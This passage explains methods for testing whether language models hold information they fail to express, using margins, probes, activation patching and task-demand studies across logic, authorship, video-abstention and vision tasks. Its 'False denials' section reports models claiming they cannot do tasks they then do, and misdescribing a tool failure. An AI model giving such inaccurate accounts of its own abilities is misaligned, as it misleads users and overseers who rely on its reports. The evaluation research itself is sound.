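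The researchers then checked how much of this information reached the model's output. For each question, they calculated a margin, the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". The margin ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89, but it was above zero on all 1,200 questions, so the model always preferred "yes". Moving the threshold, using only structures outside the test, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, moving the average margin close to zero and leaving the ranking largely unchanged.

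A tester can locate the fault by comparing the answers, the margin and a probe. If the answers are at chance but the margin ranks the cases well, the threshold is wrong. If the margin is also near chance but a probe does well, the information isn't reaching the output. If the probe does badly too, there is no sign that the model has the information. The same small model gave this last result on a puzzle about where an ant ends up after four to six moves on a grid, with an AUROC of 0.54 for the margin and 0.58 for the probe. With two or three moves, the figures were 0.59 and 0.70.

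In the logic task, the probe's advantage over the margin shrank from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in one with 8 billion parameters. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers have called hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. They tested only small models on artificial tasks, but testers who can get the probabilities should still look at them before training a probe.

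Moving the threshold can't repair every failure. The researchers also told Qwen3-4B to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't. With one order of the options, the margin's AUROC was 0.03, which means the model separated conclusions that followed from those that didn't almost perfectly but swapped the letters.

### Answers that rank the cases backwards

A preference for one answer can't produce a below-chance AUROC. Suppose a model's log-odds for "AI" are −3 for a message written by an AI and −1 for one written by a person. It calls both human. Adding 4 to both scores makes it call both AI, and adding 2 makes it get both wrong, but the human message still scores higher. The AUROC depends only on that order, so a reliable value below 0.5, or a d' below zero, means that the model tends to give higher "AI" scores to messages written by people than to those written by AIs.

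Two models failed in different ways in Laubrock's pilot on German chat messages. Claude Opus 4.6 labeled at most 14% of its own messages as AI, but its confidence ratings still separated AI from human messages fairly well. A high threshold for answering "AI" would explain that result. It wouldn't explain the result for GPT-5.4-mini, whose ratings tended to rank human messages as more likely to be AI than the AI messages.

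The main study looked inside six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Laubrock compared each base model with its post-trained version, which developers had trained further to act as an assistant. Probes separated human from AI texts in all of them. The median d' was 1.35 for short chats, 2.66 for newspaper articles and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' own answers had a d' near zero in many cases and well below it in others, such as −1.01 for the post-trained Qwen3 8B on newspaper articles. (These values come from the models' graded preferences. The actual answers often hardly varied.)

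On identical prompts, post-training lowered the sensitivity (d') of the answers in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average change across the six model families was −0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.56 to −0.11. The result also depended strongly on the wording of the prompt, as only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decrease with all three wordings that Laubrock tried.

The signs of AI writing differ between kinds of text, so these models' wrong answers do not necessarily mean that they had identified who wrote each text and reported the opposite. In the Gemma and Qwen models, a probe trained on newspaper articles ranked the chat messages backwards. A model that applies one fixed idea of AI writing to every text will therefore do well on some texts and worse than chance on others. Most of the post-trained models treated long words and a formal style as signs of AI, but the AI-written chats were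 less formal than the students' own.

Post-training had the opposite effect on judgments about negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in every base model, but the OLMo 2 base model's answers had a d' of only 0.80, and the Apertus base model's had a d' of −0.88. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, d' rose to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and to 4.54 for Apertus, the highest value the test could give. The base models may have responded to whether the city and the country belong together and missed the "not". A probe trained on statements without negation made that mistake.

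Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of these two models for an explanation and found thousands of requests to judge statements true or false, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. To test whether such examples matter, Laubrock added about 2,000 authorship judgments of news articles to a small fine-tuning run of OLMo 2. On the separate newspaper articles, d' was 2.18 with correct labels and −0.06 with random ones. On the chats, training with correct labels made the answers worse than chance (d' = −0.58). Probes still decoded authorship about as well as before. The examples had taught the model to apply what it encoded about news even to texts where that was misleading.

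Another experiment used activation patching to test which activations carried the effect of fine-tuning. This method replaces some of one model's activations with another's to see whether the answers change. Halfway through the network, swapping a base model's activations on the text itself with those of its fine-tuned version made almost no difference to authorship judgments. Swapping the activations on the words after the text, where the question was, transferred the whole effect. But for negated statements in OLMo 2, the activations on the statement carried up to 82% of the improvement at an earlier layer, so fine-tuning had changed how the model encoded those statements as well as how it read out the answer.

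### Information that vision-language models leave unused

Many vision-language models consist of a vision encoder, which turns a picture into activations, and a language model that receives them. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared how well tasks could be done using the encoder's activations alone with how well the whole model answered. One task shows a marked point in one picture and four lettered points in another, and asks which of the four matches it. To test the encoder alone, the researchers chose the lettered point whose activations were most similar to those at the marked point. The table gives the results for DINOv2, the encoder that did best on five of the six tasks.

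| Task | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model, blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point after a change of light or viewpoint | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match a part of an object | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Match a part by its function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Say which object is nearer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Match an art style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Find the odd object out | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

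The full model did little better with the picture than without it, and sometimes did worse. The information generally remained present through most of the language model's layers, so the connection between the encoder and the language model hadn't destroyed it. Optimising the prompt on 1,000 examples helped only slightly. On most tasks, fine-tuning the language model helped more than fine-tuning the encoder or the connection, which suggests that the main problem was how the language model used the information.

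The comparison slightly favors the direct method. The researchers gave it the positions of the points and specified what to compare, while the full model had to find the letters in the picture and work out the task from the question. That extra work probably explains some of the gap. Fu and colleagues saw similar drops in three open models that were widely used at the time, but those models are now old, and today's leading models may use their encoders much better.

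#### Recognising that a question has no answer

Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, tested whether models notice that a video doesn't contain the answer. Their benchmark has 1,404 pairs based on simulated physics. In one member of each pair, the model can work out the answer. In the other, a wall hides the outcome, the video stops before an unpredictable event such as a dice roll has ended, or the question itself makes no sense. The score is

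accuracy × (correct abstentions − false abstentions)

where accuracy and false abstentions come from the answerable items and correct abstentions from the unanswerable ones. If the difference in the brackets is negative, it counts as zero. A model that always answers scores 0, and so does one that never does.

When the prompt didn't mention abstaining, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of 16 models, at 0.292. Telling the models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient raised the best score to 0.568. With this instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on 83% of unanswerable items, up from 30%, while its false abstentions rose only from 1.5% to 4.2%. By the simple formula, its d' rose from about 1.6 to 2.7, so the instruction did more than make it abstain more often on all items. Some models may have scored low without the instruction because they treated the prompt as a request for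 a best guess.

The researchers trained probes on Qwen3-VL-8B to separate answerable from unanswerable items, and tested each probe on a kind of item it had not been trained on. The AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91, and was usually similar when they used only items for which the model had made up an answer. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers reported the layer that did best on the test items.

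The researchers also took the average difference in activations between unanswerable and answerable items and added it to the model's activations while it answered. With a prompt that allowed "I don't know", this raised abstentions on answerable videos from 11% to 54%. Subtracting the difference lowered abstentions on unanswerable videos from 67% to 32%. These results are good evidence that this difference can affect the answer. With the ordinary prompt, however, adding it raised abstentions only from 0% to 1%.

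Pramono and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is expression, not perception, but that seems too simple for Qwen3-VL-8B, the model they probed most closely. It got only 54% of the answerable items right, so it had trouble with the videos too. Telling it to say "I don't know" barely changed its overall score (0.142 to 0.155), because it also began declining more questions it should have answered.

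#### Detecting an answer that ignored the picture

Researchers can also use a probe to look for signs of how a model reached an answer. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried to detect answers that a model would have given without the picture, a behaviour that Asadi and colleagues had measured from models' outputs. They labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words when they removed the picture, and non-mirage-like if it instead said that it couldn't see or was unsure.

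Each pair consisted of two differently labeled paraphrases of the same question about the same picture, to keep the probe from relying on the topic. Linear probes on the main activations of two models were right 57–75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 45–67% for a classifier that saw only the words of the answers. The signal therefore seems real but fairly weak.

Another probe by Ben-Levi and colleagues reached 98%, but it used the difference between the model's activations with and without the picture. The labels came from comparing the model's responses under the same two conditions. In the non-mirage cases, one response was an admission that the picture was missing, and the probe may have detected only that admission. The researchers describe their central claim as correlational. Their probes detect whether an answer resembles a mirage, and don't show that the model had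 encoded the correct answer.

### What a probe can't establish

A probe is trained, so it may learn to make a distinction that the model never makes. In Laubrock's study, a classifier using only word frequencies reached a d' of 1.73 on the chats, higher than the typical probe. A probe on the average of the words' input codes, before the network had processed them, reached 1.48. The models' activations and the words both carried the information, so the probes don't show that any model had identified who wrote what.

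Every probe therefore needs a comparison that has no access to the model's processing, such as word counts or an untrained network. Shuffling the labels also helps, because if a probe trained on shuffled labels still scores well on new items, the test is flawed. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted which conclusions were correct better than probes did. For the 4-billion-parameter model, under the stricter marking, the AUROC was 0.95 for these features and 0.82 for the probe. Many of the wrong answers were unfinished sentences.

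Removing part of the input can show what a successful probe responds to. In the logic task, a probe still scored 0.82 when the researchers removed the premises, because many of the altered conclusions sounded implausible by themselves. For conclusions that swapped who did what to whom, the probe scored 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them. The scores on these conclusions are better evidence that the model had compared the conclusion with the premises.

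Information that a probe can decode may also play no part in the model's behaviour. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compared a model with its written reasoning turned on and off. The AUROC of a probe for errors differed by no more than 0.004 between the two modes, even though turning reasoning on cut the share of correct final answers from 29.1% to 12.8%.

To find out whether a model uses the information, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the answers change as expected. This needs controls too, because a large enough change in any direction can disrupt a model. Laubrock compared the direction that separated the two classes with 100 control directions, half of them random and half based on differences between arbitrary groups of texts. Even when the answers change as expected, the intervention may work through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

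A failed probe is not proof of absence either, for the reason given with the entity-tracking probes.

### When the task is harder than the capacity

A test always requires more than the capacity it is meant to measure. The model also has to understand the question, keep to the format and produce a reply. Psychologists who study children call these extra requirements task demands. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) gives a simple example. To see whether a model knows that "The keys to the cabinet" takes a plural verb, a tester can compare the probabilities the model gives to "are" and "is" as the next word. The tester can instead quote the words and ask the model which word is likely to come next. This second method also tests whether the model can report on its own predictions.

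In tests of word prediction, plausibility and grammar, the direct comparison generally did as well as asking the model a question, or better. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure to answer such a question isn't conclusive evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether extra task demands hurt weaker models more than stronger ones. They gave 13 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the same problems in more and less demanding forms. One problem says that a chair and a coat together cost $13 and that the chair costs $10 more than the coat. In the demanding version, the model had to write the price of the coat. In the easier version, it had to give the right answer, $1.50, a higher probability than the tempting wrong answer, $3.

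The gap between the two forms was generally smaller in larger models. This trend was statistically significant for number patterns, word prediction and grammar, but not for trick questions like the one about the coat. The less demanding tests also showed abilities earlier in one model's training. So a tester who uses only a demanding format may think an ability appears suddenly in larger models when smaller ones already had some of it.

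Larger models can still fail because of the answer format. In the logic task used by Villuri and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 84.8% when it answered freely, below the 93.2% of a model half its size. In 113 of its 1,200 replies, it wrote neither "yes" nor "no". When the researchers restricted it to those two words, it scored 94.3%.

The easiest test is not always the right one. If the claim is that a model can *say* whether a conclusion follows, a reply that gives neither answer is wrong.

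### False denials

A model may also say that it can't do something and then do it, as people with blindsight do. In the self-knowledge experiment with invented facts, Qwen2.5 1.5B denied knowing the answer to nearly every question, yet it got about half of them right.

A model may fail to report information it holds because it has been trained to refuse, which seems to explain some of Gemma 3 27B's denials of injected concepts. A denial can also misdescribe the situation. For example, a model may say that it has no access to account balances when its lookup tool has failed. A user who believed this wouldn't know to try again later.

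To check a model's denial that it can do a task, the tester asks about the ability in one conversation and sets the task in another, without mentioning the denial. The tester then measures the success rate on the items the model said it couldn't do. If each item offers two choices and the model gets 70 of 100 right, guessing is a very unlikely explanation, and the denial was false for at least some of the items. The tester should also ask the questions without the input needed to answer them, in case the wording gave away the answers.

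A model that says "I don't know" to a question that has an answer may be telling the truth. When Pramono and colleagues allowed Gemma 4 E4B to say "I don't know", it declined 25.6% of the answerable items, up from 2.8%, but its accuracy across the answerable items fell only from 47% to 46%. Unless other improvements hid the loss, it was mostly declining questions it would have got wrong, so its "I don't know" was usually true.

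The next check depends on both the claim and the result.

| The model says | Test result | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| It can | Passes | Remove the necessary input, then try harder cases across the claimed range |
| It can | Fails | Try a forced choice and a graded score; if both fail and the model is open, train a probe with controls |
| It can't | Passes | Rule out luck and clues in the wording, then see whether it succeeds when asked in the ordinary way |
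| It can't | Fails | Reduce the task demands or add worked examples before concluding that the capacity is missing |
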